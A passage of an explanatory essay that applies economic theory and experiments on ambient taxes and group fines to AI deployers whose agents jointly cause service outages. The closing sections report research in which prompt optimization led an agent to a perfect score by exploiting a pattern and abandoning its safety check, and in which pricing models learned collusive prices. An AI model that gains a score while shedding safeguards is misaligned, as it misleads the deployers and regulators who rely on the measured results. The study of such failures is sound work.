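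Patchy measurement has a similar effect. Braden and Segerson expected regulators to take occasional samples at a few sites, so a farmer's efforts would barely show in the results. If the regulator detected only a tenth of the outages, a rate of 1 would produce 0.2 units of caution. Multiplying the rate by ten would correct this on average but would also magnify the effect of luck on each bill.

### Paying for what others did

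Suppose one deployer takes no caution while the other four take 2 units each. The harm rises to $84,000, and with a target of $80,000 everyone pays $4,000. The careless deployer saved only $2,000 on caution, so it ends up worse off. But the other four together pay $16,000 for something they did not do. Braden and Segerson describe the complaint as "equal punishment for unequal pollution".

The situation can arise even if no company gains by being careless, because companies make mistakes and some will test the rule. Segerson suggested combining the tax with the fixed penalty, which would let the regulator vary the tax rates and reward "good" polluters. That helps only if the regulator can tell which polluters are good, and Segerson warned that charging polluters different rates might be illegal. The objection therefore still applies wherever the law requires a link between what a company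 did and what it pays.

The tax can also drive the wrong companies out. Farmers cannot refuse the tax, as Segerson noted, but they can give up farming. Suppose each deployer accounts for an equal part of the harm, $16,000 when it is careful, and spends $2,000 on caution. Society then benefits from a deployer's business only if the business is worth more than $18,000. If the target is zero, a business worth $50,000 is taxed $80,000 and closes, although society would be better off with it open. If the target is $80,000, a business worth $10,000 pays no tax and stays open, although it does more harm than good. The target of $64,000 leads both businesses to the right decision, because each deployer pays for the $16,000 of harm that its own presence adds. But to choose that target, the regulator has to know what the harm would have been without each company.

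### When the rate responds to the harm

The bills may shrink without any such deduction if the regulator adjusts the rate. In Karp's model, the rate rises while pollution exceeds the target and falls while pollution is below it, much as a Florida law raises land taxes when phosphorus in the Everglades stays too high. Firms know this, so they emit less, partly to keep the rate low. They have more reason to do so under an ambient tax than under a tax on their own emissions, because each pays the rate on everyone's pollution, so a lower rate is enough to keep pollution at the target.

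Karp compared what a firm pays in the long run under the two taxes, both starting from the first unit of pollution. The ambient tax costs the firm less if

*n* + 1 > *rs* ÷ (*αx*)

where *n* is the number of firms, *r* the interest rate at which they discount the future, *s* the rate that would achieve the target if it never changed, *α* the speed at which the rate responds to excess pollution and *x* each firm's part of the target. Fast adjustment and patient firms favour the ambient tax. So does a small number of firms, since adding firms to a fixed target raises *s* and lowers *x*.

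For the five deployers, *s* is 1 and *x* is 16. Suppose the harm figures are yearly, the deployers discount the future at 10% a year, and the tax rate rises by 1.1 cents a year for every $10,000 of excess harm. The ambient rate then settles at 12 cents, and each deployer pays $9,600. A tax on each deployer's own harm settles at about 82 cents and costs each one about $13,200. But if the rate rises by only 1 cent, the ambient tax costs each deployer $16,000, more than the roughly $13,400 it would pay under a tax on its own harm. If the rate rises by 1.25 cents or more, the ambient rate falls to zero, because the threat of an increase is enough to hold the harm down.

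The ambient tax is thus lighter only once the firms' restraint has pushed its rate below a sixth of the full level. That is a demanding condition, and Karp's comparison also assumes that firms fix their plans at the start. If they instead keep reacting to the current rate, the tax can settle at many different levels, the lowest of which is the one reached under fixed plans. A firm may then pollute more today because it expects a higher rate to make the others cut back.

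Karp found that even where all firms would pay less under the ambient tax, each would gain by installing its own cheap meter, because it would then pay only for its own emissions. If all of them did so, their taxes would rise.

### Deployers that cooperate

If the five deployers decide on their caution together, each considers all five tax bills instead of only its own. A unit of caution then saves the group $10,000 in tax, although it prevents only $2,000 of harm. At a rate of 1, they choose 10 units each, which eliminates the outages and costs them $250,000. With a target of $80,000 and rewards for harm below it, they collect $400,000 from the regulator and make a profit of $150,000. The total cost to society is $250,000 instead of $90,000. In practice, the easiest way to earn the reward might be to switch off agents that customers want to use.

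Without the reward, cooperating deployers have no reason to go beyond the target, so they stop at 2 units each. Hansen saw that Segerson's scheme encourages such coalitions and designed the damage-based tax to make them less likely. In *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, Millock and Salanié (2005) describe Hansen's proposal as a floor on the tax payment and agree that it helps. They also prove that it cannot fully work when luck or measurement error affects the total. In the example with luck, charging only for harm above $80,000 leads independent deployers to take 1.5 units and cooperating ones to take 2.5. Both groups miss the best level, though each mistake costs society only $625.

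Cooperation is not bad in itself. Millock and Salanié point out that a regulator who knows that polluters cooperate fully can divide the tax rate by their number. The five deployers would then each pay 20 cents per dollar of losses, or $16,000, and together they would exactly cover what the customers lost. This is the equal split, which fails only when deployers decide separately. The lower rate also reduces risk, because $10,000 in losses from bad luck costs each company only $2,000.

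But a regulator rarely knows how well a group cooperates. Millock and Salanié mention an industrial estate in Gujarat with more than 400 chemical plants, where the industry association charges its own members fees and fines to reduce pollution. Outsiders would find it hard to judge how well such arrangements work, and a wrong guess has serious consequences.

| Rate on total harm | Deployers act independently | Deployers cooperate |
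|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 0.4 units each, total cost $96,400 | 2 units each, total cost $90,000 |
| $1 | 2 units each, total cost $90,000 | 10 units each, total cost $250,000 |

If the two cases are equally likely, the best single rate is about 23 cents, and at that rate independent deployers take less than half a unit of caution.

The regulator cannot let the group choose its rate. Independent deployers should face the high rate, but it costs each of them $82,000 in tax and caution, compared with $19,280 at the low rate, so each would need a payment of at least $62,720 to accept it. Cooperating deployers would accept the high rate for $32,000, because it costs them $50,000 each, compared with $18,000 at the low rate. Any offer that attracts the independent deployers therefore attracts the cooperating ones too. Millock and Salanié proved that, in general, if groups choose their own terms,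 the more cooperative ones never end up with a lower rate, although they are the ones that need it.

The proposed solution is to offer polluters a different choice, between a low ambient tax and monitoring with a full-rate tax on their own emissions. With monitoring, an independent deployer would pay $16,000 for its own harm and $2,000 for caution, a total of $18,000, compared with $19,280 under the low ambient tax. Cooperating deployers pay $18,000 either way, so they have no reason to ask for monitoring. The regulator then has to monitor only the groups that don't cooperate. It also has to pay most of the cost of monitoring, because independent deployers would choose the ambient tax too if monitoring cost them more than $1,280 each.

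### How far the theory fits AI agents

The tax suits a platform with a handful of known deployers and a harm that someone can measure in dollars. Outages are a good case because a platform can record them continuously, whereas an inspector takes occasional samples from a river. Deployers may also be able to learn their own effect more easily than farmers can, for example by slowing an agent down for an hour and watching the service. But a harm such as the gradual distortion of news articles may have no agreed total to tax.

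Charging everyone in full works less well when the harm depends on a combination of actions, because the best choice for one deployer depends on what the others do. In the lake example, the lake can still absorb three portions of pollutant, but now five factories have one portion each. Storing a portion costs $30,000 and the fish are worth $100,000, so two factories should store theirs. This outcome is stable if a regulator charges every factory the full $100,000 when the fish die. But if all five expect the others to dump, none will store, since one factory alone cannot save the fish. Similarly, charging both driving agents' deployers in full for the delayed ambulance gives each a reason to change which side its agent pulls over to, but if both change at once, the agents will still block the road.

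In such cases the deployers have to talk to each other. Kotchen and Segerson, in *The Use of Group-Level Approaches to Environmental and Natural Resource Policy*, concluded that when a policy requires coordination, its success depends on whether the group has or can create institutions for coordinating. A shared platform could provide one. It would also let deployers coordinate to collect rewards, which is a reason to leave rewards out of the policy.

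Monitoring each deployer, as Millock and Salanié propose, works when contributions add up, as with requests to an overloaded server. But if the harm arises only from the combination of the agents' actions, there is no separate harm from each deployer to tax.

The number of deployers is also less stable than the number of farms. Karp showed that when firms split into smaller ones under an ambient tax, the group's tax bill multiplies, because every new firm is taxed on the total harm. A company that runs several agents would therefore register as few deployers as it could. If the regulator paid rewards, the company would register as many as it could, since ten shell companies would collect ten rewards for the same reduction in harm. Shell companies without assets could also not pay their taxes. A regulator would need to trace deployers to their owners and perhaps require deposits.

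Deployers on one platform often compete for customers, which Segerson's model leaves out. *Emission Control in an n-Firm Oligopoly Game with Product Differentiation* (2025) finds that a higher ambient charge still reduces pollution when competing firms choose their output and technology. But it cites earlier work by Ganguli and Raju in which a higher charge sometimes increased total pollution when two firms competed on price. A regulator would need to check how the deployers compete before assuming that a higher charge means less harm.

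## What happened when people were charged for a group's pollution?

In theory, an ambient tax leads every polluter to take the efficient amount of care. Economists have tested this since the 1990s by paying people to play polluters in a laboratory. Groups usually came close to the target, but individual players often didn't act as the theory predicted, and some lost a lot of money because of other players' choices. Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly studied other group incentives, such as shared fishing quotas.

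### The standard experiment

Spraggon (2002), in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, ran one of the first tests of Segerson's rules. Spraggon (2007), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, describes the design in detail. Six players form a group for 25 rounds. In each round, every player picks a number *x* from 0 to 100, which stands for an amount of pollution, and earns

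25 − 0.002(100 − *x*)²

points before tax. Without a rule, everyone picks 100 and earns 25 points. But each unit does 0.3 points of harm to outsiders, so the best choice for society is 25 per player, or 150 in total.

The tax depends only on the group's total. Each player pays 0.3 points for every unit above 150 and receives 0.3 points for every unit below it. A player's best choice is then 25, whatever the others do. Choosing 25 lowers a player's earnings by 11.25 points, to 13.75.

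Spraggon measures a rule's efficiency as the part of the possible gain that the group achieves:

efficiency = (*W* − *W*₀) ÷ (*W*\* − *W*₀)

*W* is the players' earnings minus the harm to outsiders. It excludes tax payments, which only move money between the players and the regulator. *W* is −30 if nobody cuts back (*W*₀) and 37.5 at the optimum (*W*\*).

When all six players had the same payoffs and knew it, their total averaged 158, compared with 600 without a rule, and efficiency was 96%. Nalbantian and Schotter had earlier suggested that such groups need costly monitoring or competition between teams. Spraggon's 2002 experiment showed that a well-designed charge on the total could control it without either, even when chance affected the result.

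However, none of the four rules in that experiment made every individual comply, and players who chose the optimum could still owe large fines. If five players choose 25 and the sixth stays at 100, the total is 225 and everyone owes 22.5 points. The sixth player ends the round with 2.5 points, less than the 13.75 they would have earned by complying, but the five who complied each lose 8.75 points.

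Spraggon therefore warned that a firm might ignore the target to hurt its competitors. In this example, the sixth player gives up 11.25 points to make each of five rivals lose 22.5. AI deployers on a shared platform often compete for the same customers, and one with large cash reserves could afford to do this until the others left.

### Large and small players

Spraggon (2004), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents*, found that groups of unequal players could also reach the target, but with substantial inefficiency and inequality. In the version the 2007 paper describes, three large players could choose up to 125 and three small ones up to 75. The efficient choices are 50 for large players and 0 for small ones. Each player gives up 11.25 points by choosing efficiently, so all six would earn the same if they all did so.

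Instead, the large players chose 35 on average and the small ones about 22. The large players cut back more than they should have and took home an average of C$7.29, while the small players took home C$13.91.

Both types had moved towards 25, one-sixth of the target. If every player had chosen exactly 25, the total would have been 150 and a regulator would have seen perfect compliance. But efficiency would have been only 89%, because the large players would have made expensive cuts that the small ones could have made more cheaply. Similarly, a regulator that sees only total outages could not tell whether the AI deployers that can prevent outages most cheaply are the ones doing so.

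In the doctoral thesis *Exogenous targeting instruments for eliciting efficiency in groups*, Spraggon (1999) attributed such departures to a preference for equal treatment and to error. Error alone would raise the small players' average, since nobody can choose less than zero. In *Individual Decision Making in Exogenous Targeting Instrument Experiments*, Spraggon (2002) classified about two-thirds of players as maximizing their own payoff, 28% as pursuing some other preference and 6% as choosing at random.

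Deployers on a platform may not know how many other companies use it, let alone what caution costs those companies. Spraggon's 2007 experiment varied how much of this kind of information participants had.

| Players | What each player knew | Average total (target 150) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Everyone's payoffs | 158 | 96% |
| Equal | Own payoffs and group size | 175 | 87% |
| Equal | Own payoffs only | 151 | 89% |
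| Unequal | Everyone's payoffs | 170 | 85% |
| Unequal | Own payoffs and group size | 175 | 82% |
| Unequal | Own payoffs only | 197 | 80% |

Each row covers just three groups, and the players with full information came from a different university, so small differences between rows mean little. Every group cut pollution by about two-thirds or more on average. But in the last row, large players went bankrupt and missed 40 of their 225 turns, whereas nobody went bankrupt when the players knew each other's payoffs. Spraggon (2013), in *The impact of information and cost heterogeneity on firm behaviour*, likewise concluded that reaching the group target can hide inefficiency, particularly when players know little.

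### Taxes compared with fines

In most of these experiments, players' pollution harms only outsiders. *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments* (Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas, 2005) compared four rules in an experiment where players suffered from the pollution themselves, as deployers would if outages also interrupted their own agents. One rule was an input tax, a charge on something observable that leads to pollution, such as fertilizer. A fee per request to the shared service would be similar for AI agents.

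The input tax and the ambient tax were very efficient and reliable, and a group fine was fairly efficient and reliable. An ambient tax combined with a subsidy for low pollution left society worse off than no regulation, and its effects were very unpredictable. An earlier version of the study, *Efficiency of Nonpoint Source Pollution Instruments with Externality Among Polluters* (Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas, 2002), reported that an "ambient tax" reduced welfare. That tax probably included the subsidy, in which case the two versions agree.

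The subsidy alone cannot explain the failure, because Spraggon's tax also included a subsidy and worked well. Players who benefit from lower pollution may have had an extra reason to cut back too far together, since they gained from that as well as from the subsidy.

Alpízar and colleagues compared a collective fine with a random one in an experiment with students and managers of Costa Rican coffee mills. Players worked in pairs, and each could cut pollution by 0 to 3 units. If both cut by 2 units, which was best for society, each earned 74 points. If the pair cut by fewer than 4 units in total, they split a fine of 34 points in the collective version. In the random version, one player, chosen by chance, paid the whole fine, and the other received the whole subsidy for the pair's cuts.

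The two rules had the same average payoffs and the same stable outcomes. Both players could settle on cutting by 2 units, or both on cutting by 1 unit for 47 points each. Each pair played at least five rounds under one rule, then the players changed partners and played under the other. The table gives the percentage of choices in which both players cut by 2 units.

| Players | First game | Second game |
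|---|---|---|
| Managers (16 pairs) | Collective fine: 25% | Random fine: 60% |
| Students (21 pairs) | Collective fine: 35% | Random fine: 47% |
| Students (16 pairs) | Random fine: 36% | Collective fine: 59% |

Experience mattered more than the type of fine. The managers' results alone suggest that random fines work far better, but the last group of students improved just as clearly when they moved from the random fine to the collective one. The published test of the first games is unreliable because the table behind it lists identical counts for both student groups, but the round-by-round results support the same conclusion.

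Even with experience, pairs missed the best outcome about half the time. Students mostly cut pollution too little, while managers cut too much about as often as too little. Every manager who paid a random fine made larger cuts in later rounds. Only about half of the fined students did, and many of those soon stopped. Most laboratory studies use students, so these studies may understate how seriously a company would take a fine.

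Both fines were also hard on a careful player with a careless partner. If one player cut pollution by 2 units and the other by 1, the collective fine left the first with 32 points and the second with 72. Compared with full cooperation, the careful player lost 42 points and the careless one lost 2. Under the random fine, the careful player could end the round 60 points down. Some participants privately told the experimenters that the random fine was unfair to firms that had complied.

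Segerson's 2022 review of the field, *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management*, found that charges that grow with the group's total pollution tend to do better than fixed fines or bonuses, as the theory predicts.

### Letting the players talk

A fixed fine can lead to a good outcome or a bad one, and players who can talk beforehand can agree on the good one. Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2006) confirmed in *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* that talking makes fixed fines more efficient. But under a tax combined with a subsidy, players who could talk cut pollution more than was efficient.

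Hansen had foreseen this collusion over rewards. If six players in Spraggon's experiment had all agreed to choose 0, each would have earned 50 points, compared with 13.75 if they had all chosen 25.

Groups can also cut pollution too far for reasons other than subsidies. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, tested two taxes, one that rose in proportion to pollution and one that did not. Total pollution was close to the best level under both taxes when players could not talk to each other, but fell considerably below it when they could. Segerson attributes this to a target stricter than the best level. Players then owe tax even at the best level, so they can save money by agreeing to cut further.

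According to Segerson, a tax that paid no rewards and set its target at the efficient level produced efficient results whether or not players cooperated, as long as chance did not affect the total. This tax seems the safest version for a platform whose deployers may talk to each other, because the regulator doesn't need to know whether they do. But outages don't meet that condition, because they depend partly on chance. Segerson notes that Vossler and colleagues found that, under uncertainty, talking could lead players to cut pollution too much even with a fixed fine.

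### A tax that relies on cooperation

Suter and colleagues also tested what they called the "average Pigouvian tax", the lower rate that Millock and Salanié suggested for groups that cooperate. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, makes polluters pay for the harm they cause. The average rate is the full ambient tax divided by the number of players, and the players pay it only on pollution above the efficient level.

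In groups of six that could talk for free, Suter and colleagues found this tax about as efficient as the full one. Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2016), in *Nonpoint source pollution*, tested whether this would hold if talking cost something, since real meetings take time and money. They put students in groups of eight for 24 rounds. Each student invested up to 20 tokens a round, and the instructions avoided words such as "pollution" so that players would respond only to the payoffs.

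Each token did 52 points of harm. The full tax would have charged every player 52 points for each token above the group's target of 64, while the average tax charged each player 6.5 points. Players acting alone would each invest 19 tokens, for a group total of 152. If the group maximized its joint earnings, each would invest 8, for a total of 64, the target.

Some groups could never talk. The others could exchange written messages every four rounds, on different terms.

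| Chance to talk | Average total (best: 64) |
|---|---|
| None | 110 |
| Free | 85 |
| Compulsory, 200 points each | 91 |
| By majority vote, 10 points for each player who voted yes | 90 |
| By majority vote, 200 points for each player who voted yes | 109 |

Even without talking, the groups achieved almost half of the reduction from 152 to 64, so a calculation that assumes people are selfish underestimates what a low tax can do. When groups could talk for free, the total fell clearly below the level without talk. The results for costly talk are less certain because Sarr and colleagues ran only four groups in each of those conditions. The averages for compulsory and cheap talk are close to the average for free talk, but neither differs significantly from the result without talk.

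The high fee did harm mainly by keeping groups from talking. Groups voted to talk on 8 of 16 occasions when it cost 10 points, but on only 1 of 16 when it cost 200. Players who voted no could still join the conversation without paying, so they could free ride on those who paid. When a group did vote to talk, its pollution fell by at least as much as when talking was free. Under the low fee, players who voted to talk later polluted less than those who voted against. A platform could similarly use deployers' willingness to attend a meeting about outages to predict which of them will do more to prevent outages.

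In *Is the "average Pigouvian tax" robust to the size of the group*, Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2021) let players talk to each other at no cost and varied the group size. Players chose the efficient level 79% of the time in groups of four, but only 60% of the time in groups of eight.

The likely explanation is that cooperation was riskier in the larger groups. A player who cooperated alone earned 32% less than if everyone had been selfish, compared with 23% less in groups of four. To check this, Sarr and colleagues ran a second set of eight-player groups in which each token did less harm, which reduced the loss from cooperating alone to 10%. These players chose the efficient level 85% of the time. In Suter and colleagues' groups, the loss was only about 3%, which may explain why the tax worked so well there.

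The size of a group may therefore matter less to a regulator than what a company loses by being careful when nobody else is. That loss could be large for AI deployers, since a company that slows its agents down may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Fisheries, farms and the Everglades

Most of these findings come from students playing for small amounts of money. In the experiments by Spraggon, Alpízar and colleagues, and Sarr and colleagues, the group's total was simply the sum of the players' choices. A framework by Kotchen and Segerson also covers cases with thresholds and cases where the result depends on the least careful member of the group. Joint harms from interacting AI agents often resemble these last two kinds of case, so good results from experiments that only add up choices are weak evidence about them.

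Florida's Everglades Forever Act, which ties land taxes to phosphorus, is probably the closest any law comes to an ambient tax. *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies* (Vossler, Suter and Poe, 2013) describes it as unusual because changes in the tax rate depend explicitly on an environmental result. It is milder than a pure ambient tax because each landowner's bill depends on the land they hold, and the group's pollution changes only the rate. A fall in phosphorus would be hard to attribute to the tax alone, since weather and other farming rules also affect runoff.

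In an experiment with 160 students at the University of Tennessee, Vossler and colleagues tested the adjustable tax rate from Karp's model. In later rounds, the groups met the pollution target on average in every version of the experiment, whether the rate started high or low and changed quickly or slowly. The regulator did not have to know the players' costs. But the final tax rates varied widely between versions, apparently because some players cut back to lower future rates while others considered only the current round. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident of reaching its target, but could not tell companies in advance what they would pay.

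Fishery managers use group penalties more often, as Segerson describes. They set a quota for a whole fleet and usually close the fishery for the rest of the season once the fleet reaches it. In the Hawaiian swordfish fishery, for example, all vessels share one limit on the number of sea turtles they catch by accident. A closure works much like a group fine, except that the vessels lose fishing days instead of money.

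Shared quotas can reduce risk, because a vessel with an unlucky catch can draw on what others have not used. But they can also lead each crew to hurry to fish before the others use up the quota. A similar rule for AI agents might suspend every agent on a platform for the rest of the month once outages passed a limit. Deployers would then have a reason to run their agents as much as possible in the first week.

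Smaller groups seem to help. Segerson cites a study by Abbott and others of a North Pacific trawl fishery, where dividing the quota among cooperatives gave vessel owners more reason to manage their catch than a single limit for the fleet. New England's fishery managers let owners choose whether to join a group with its own quota. Voluntary membership makes the evidence harder to interpret, because careful owners may be more likely to join, and they would do well as a group under almost any rule.

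Other programmes reward groups. In Mexico, for instance, some communities are paid for reducing deforestation and decide for themselves how to share the money. Such payments have generally worked, particularly where local government is strong. Experiments with farmers, miners and villagers in several countries found that groups did better when their members trusted each other, had good leaders and helped to design the scheme. Companies whose agents merely use the same service may have none of these advantages, so the success of villages and cooperatives is a poor guide to how those companies would behave.

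A closer comparison is an industry that a regulator threatens with costly rules unless its overall performance improves. Segerson reports evidence that such threats can work but that some firms leave the effort to others, except perhaps where a strong trade association can monitor and punish its members. In a model by Dawson and Segerson, a few firms do enough to prevent the rules while the rest do nothing.

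### Would anyone accept such a tax?

Boun My, Cochard and Ziegelmeyer (2007) write in *On the Acceptability of the Ambient Tax Mechanism* that pollution managers commonly believe ambient taxes would be hard for polluters to accept. The paper's experiment let players choose between an ambient tax and an individual tax with a certain payoff. Spraggon's results suggest that large polluters would have good reason to prefer even a fairly low certain payoff, because they earned only about half as much as small polluters under the ambient tax.

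Sarr and colleagues also doubt that governments could adopt the full tax. They expect people to see it as very unfair, a complaint that Braden and Segerson described. A company that lost money because of others' choices, as careful players did in the laboratory, would probably complain to a court or a legislator.

Apart from a suitable target and the average tax, researchers have tested two ways to make the burden lighter:

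- **A cap on the bill.** Sarr (2013) tested an ambient tax with an upper limit. It was efficient when players could talk freely and agree on the better of the possible outcomes.
- **A shared safeguard.** *Coordinating with a mix of instruments to regulate diffuse pollution* describes an experiment in which players could avoid an ambient tax either by polluting less or by contributing to a buffer zone, and the groups reached their target. AI deployers might similarly pay for spare capacity on the service they share.

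Companies pay less under the average tax and the cap, but they have to trust each other, which brings back much of the problem the full tax was meant to remove.

These problems help to explain why pure ambient taxes remain rare. Such taxes are most useful where a regulator cannot observe individual polluters, but then the regulator also cannot show a company that its bill reflects anything the company did. Where the regulator can afford to monitor each polluter, a tax on individual emissions is easier to defend. The studies of real group incentives that Segerson reviews mostly concern fixed rewards or penalties, so there is little field evidence on ambient taxes, which performed best in laboratory experiments.

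A regulator that still wanted to try an ambient tax could phase it in. In Alpízar's experiment, both students and managers made much better choices in their second game, and Segerson reports that lenient early targets can help groups build trust. A platform could therefore first tell its deployers what they would have owed each month, and charge them only after they had seen how their own caution affected the total.

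## Do AI agents respond to group penalties as the theory assumes?

The theory of ambient taxes and group fines assumes that each polluter both pays the penalty and chooses how much care to take. With AI agents, the deployer pays, but the agent decides whether to send another request or double-check a result. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, compare supervising an agent to employing someone whose effort the employer cannot see. This problem of hidden action occurs at two levels, because the regulator cannot see how careful the deployer is and the deployer cannot fully see what its agent does.

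A penalty can change an agent's behaviour in three ways. In the first, the deployer pays the penalty and then redesigns the agent, for example by capping the number of requests. This route is closest to the theory because a company trying to save money makes the decision. It works only if the deployer can find out which changes to its agent reduce the harm.

The deployer can also state in the agent's instructions what each unit of harm will cost. This is easy and takes effect at once, but the agent has to understand the figures and act on them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn against assuming that it will. There is little evidence that language models have stable preferences, and a company cannot be sure what its agent is trying to achieve.

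Finally, the deployer can include the penalty in the agent's training reward. The agent doesn't have to understand the penalty, since training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. But this works only if the score reflects the real harm, the agent tries the cautious action often enough to learn from it, and that action noticeably changes the score.

### Telling agents the payoffs

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game around Holmström's finding that people who share a reward make too little effort. Two agents each choose among several options whose values are visible. One of each agent's options is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which, by running a check. An agent that runs the check is charged a fee and gives up 0.35 points it could have earned by answering an easy question. It can then post a warning. The pair succeeds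 if both agents choose their best safe option.

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the pair succeeded if the tested model ran the check and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 point in total, and the model received a share *α* of it. If the fee is *k*, checking pays when

*α* > 0.35 + *k*

With a fee of 0.10, the threshold is 45%, so an equal split of the point is enough. With a fee of 0.20, the threshold is 55%, so a selfish agent on an equal split will skip the check, even though the check would earn the pair 1 point and cost 0.55.

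Malenfant tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia 45 times on each of 67 combinations of fee and share, or 3,015 decisions per model. The empirical threshold is the share at which a model starts to check more than half the time. The table shows the average distance between this threshold and the predicted one over nine fees, and how often each model checked.

| Model | Average error | All cases where checking lost points | Share 0.05 below threshold | Share 0.05 above threshold |
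|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No threshold | 70.2% | 66.9% | 99.3% |
| Fable 5 | No threshold | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly like the companies in the theory. Opus switched near the predicted threshold, but it checked more often when checking cost it a lot than when checking cost it a little. Muse and Fable checked most of the time whatever the payoffs.

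The models that helped others at the expense of their own payoff understood the payoffs. When asked which action had the higher payoff, every model was right at least 99.7% of the time. In its stated reasons, Fable typically acknowledged that skipping the check would earn it 0.05 more, but rejected that option because the other agent would make an unsafe choice. Muse sometimes gave the same kind of reason and sometimes took the higher payoff.

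Fable's restraint in the scripted version did not carry over to the full game, where its partner was another copy of the model and success depended on several later steps. In the full game, Fable checked only 27% of the time at a fee of 0.10 and never at a fee of 0.40, and no pair succeeded. Perhaps Fable helped in the scripted version because the harm there was certain. Joint harms among AI agents are more like the full game, since the effect of any one agent's caution is uncertain, so even agents like Fable may still need penalties.

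The full game also reproduces the trust problem of a group fine. At a fee of 0.10, an agent loses 0.45 points by checking and gains 0.50 if the group succeeds, so checking is worthwhile only if there is at least a 90% chance that all the others do their part. In a group of ten, each of the other nine must be about 99% reliable. Opus checked 90% of the time in pairs but only 15% in groups of ten. GPT-5.6 Sol checked 96% of the time in groups of ten, though all ten agents chose correctly in only 69% of games. Whether a group fine works may therefore depend on which model the deployers use.

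### A perfect score without the safety check

Deployers will change their agents if a penalty gives them a reason to improve the results. Malenfant imitated this with GEPA, a program that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. Between rounds, the model reviews its past attempts and their scores and proposes new instructions.

After Muse's instructions were optimized, its pairs' success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the rate at which they ran the check fell from 51% to 0.3%. In Malenfant's game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. All three sets of optimized instructions for Muse included a rule based on this pattern, which was to avoid the top option and take the next best.

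Agents using this shortcut would have escaped a penalty on outcomes, and rightly so at first, because they avoided the harm. The optimized agents succeeded every time in familiar conditions, but their success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when Malenfant reversed it. With its original, unoptimized instructions, Muse succeeded 89% and 100% of the time in the same two tests.

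Something similar could happen on the shared service if outages always occurred on Monday mornings. A deployer facing an ambient tax could stop monitoring its agent's load and switch the agent off on Mondays instead. Outages and taxes would fall until customers changed their habits, and a regulator that measured only outages would have no warning. A far-sighted company would keep the monitoring because it would have to pay for later outages too. But if a program learns only from past scores, nothing in its training favors keeping a safeguard that has not yet affected those scores. The regulator or the deployer therefore has to test agents in conditions other than those they were optimized in.

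Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, does this during optimization. It creates several versions of each game that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options. It then replays each version with and without the check, and credits the check only if it improved the result in every version. With instructions from CREDIT, Muse ran every check and succeeded every time in all three conditions. Muse also kept checking when the pattern was reversed, although only 7% of checks then improved the result. A deployer can use CREDIT only if it has a simulator in which it can change the hidden facts.

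### Training agents on a shared result

When several agents train together, the simplest method is to reward each agent for the team's whole result. Companies cannot each be charged for the whole harm in the same way, because their payments would add up to more than the harm. But a training reward is only a number, so every agent can receive the full amount without diluting any agent's incentive.

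Agents have difficulty learning from a shared reward because each agent's score also depends on what the others did. In the five-deployer example, suppose one agent raises its caution from 1 unit to 2 during a training round, while the other four happen to cut theirs by 3 units in total. The agent's extra caution prevents $2,000 of harm, but the total harm rises by $4,000. The shared reward therefore falls, and training pushes the agent towards less caution. These chance effects average out over many rounds, but this takes more rounds when there are more agents.

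A difference reward removes most of this noise. It pays an agent the team's total minus what the total would have been without that agent:

*D*ᵢ = *G* − *G*₋ᵢ

In the example, each agent adds 20 − 2*a* to the harm, where *a* is its caution. The cautious agent's reward therefore rises from −18 to −16, whatever the other four do. Because *G*₋ᵢ doesn't depend on agent *i*'s action, subtracting it doesn't change the agent's incentive. A difference reward is thus an ambient tax whose target is the harm that would have occurred without the agent.

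Difference rewards can still fail when the harm has a threshold. When five factories are dumping in the lake example, removing any one of them saves no fish, so each factory's difference reward is zero and none learns to stop.

Early work on these methods, such as Wolpert and Tumer (2001) and Foerster and others (2018), usually estimated what would have happened otherwise, because resetting a physical environment is expensive or impossible. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that agents that communicate in text can return to any decision whose inputs were recorded and try a different choice.

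Free riding also occurs in teams of language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on the others, as a persistent problem. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), two models solve mathematics problems in sequence, and each earns credit according to how much worse the result is without it. This method often improved their answers, though the gains varied between models and problem sets.

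*LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) builds the pollution tax into training. A central "tax planner" learns which taxes and subsidies maximize the agents' total reward, and each agent trains on its own reward adjusted by them. The method did better than earlier ones in two standard test games. But the planner sees the full state of the game and every agent's actions, information a regulator lacks when actions are hidden.

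Rival deployers also don't train their agents together, so each would have to simulate the others, and what an agent learns depends heavily on the opponents it trains against. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices in a two-seller market. A model trained against copies of itself learned a fixed markup and ended up near the competitive price. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices at the monopoly level, and a model trained against a rival that kept undercutting it learned to match the cuts.

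None of the models learned to start the price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, even though it would have been profitable. They hardly ever tried one, so training had little to reinforce. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the models learned to start them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations similar to the forced ones. Similarly, a deployer that adds a penalty to the training reward may have to make its agent try acting cautiously in many different situations before the penalty has any effect. However, these models were very small, and larger ones may explore more.

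### Do penalties stop collusion?

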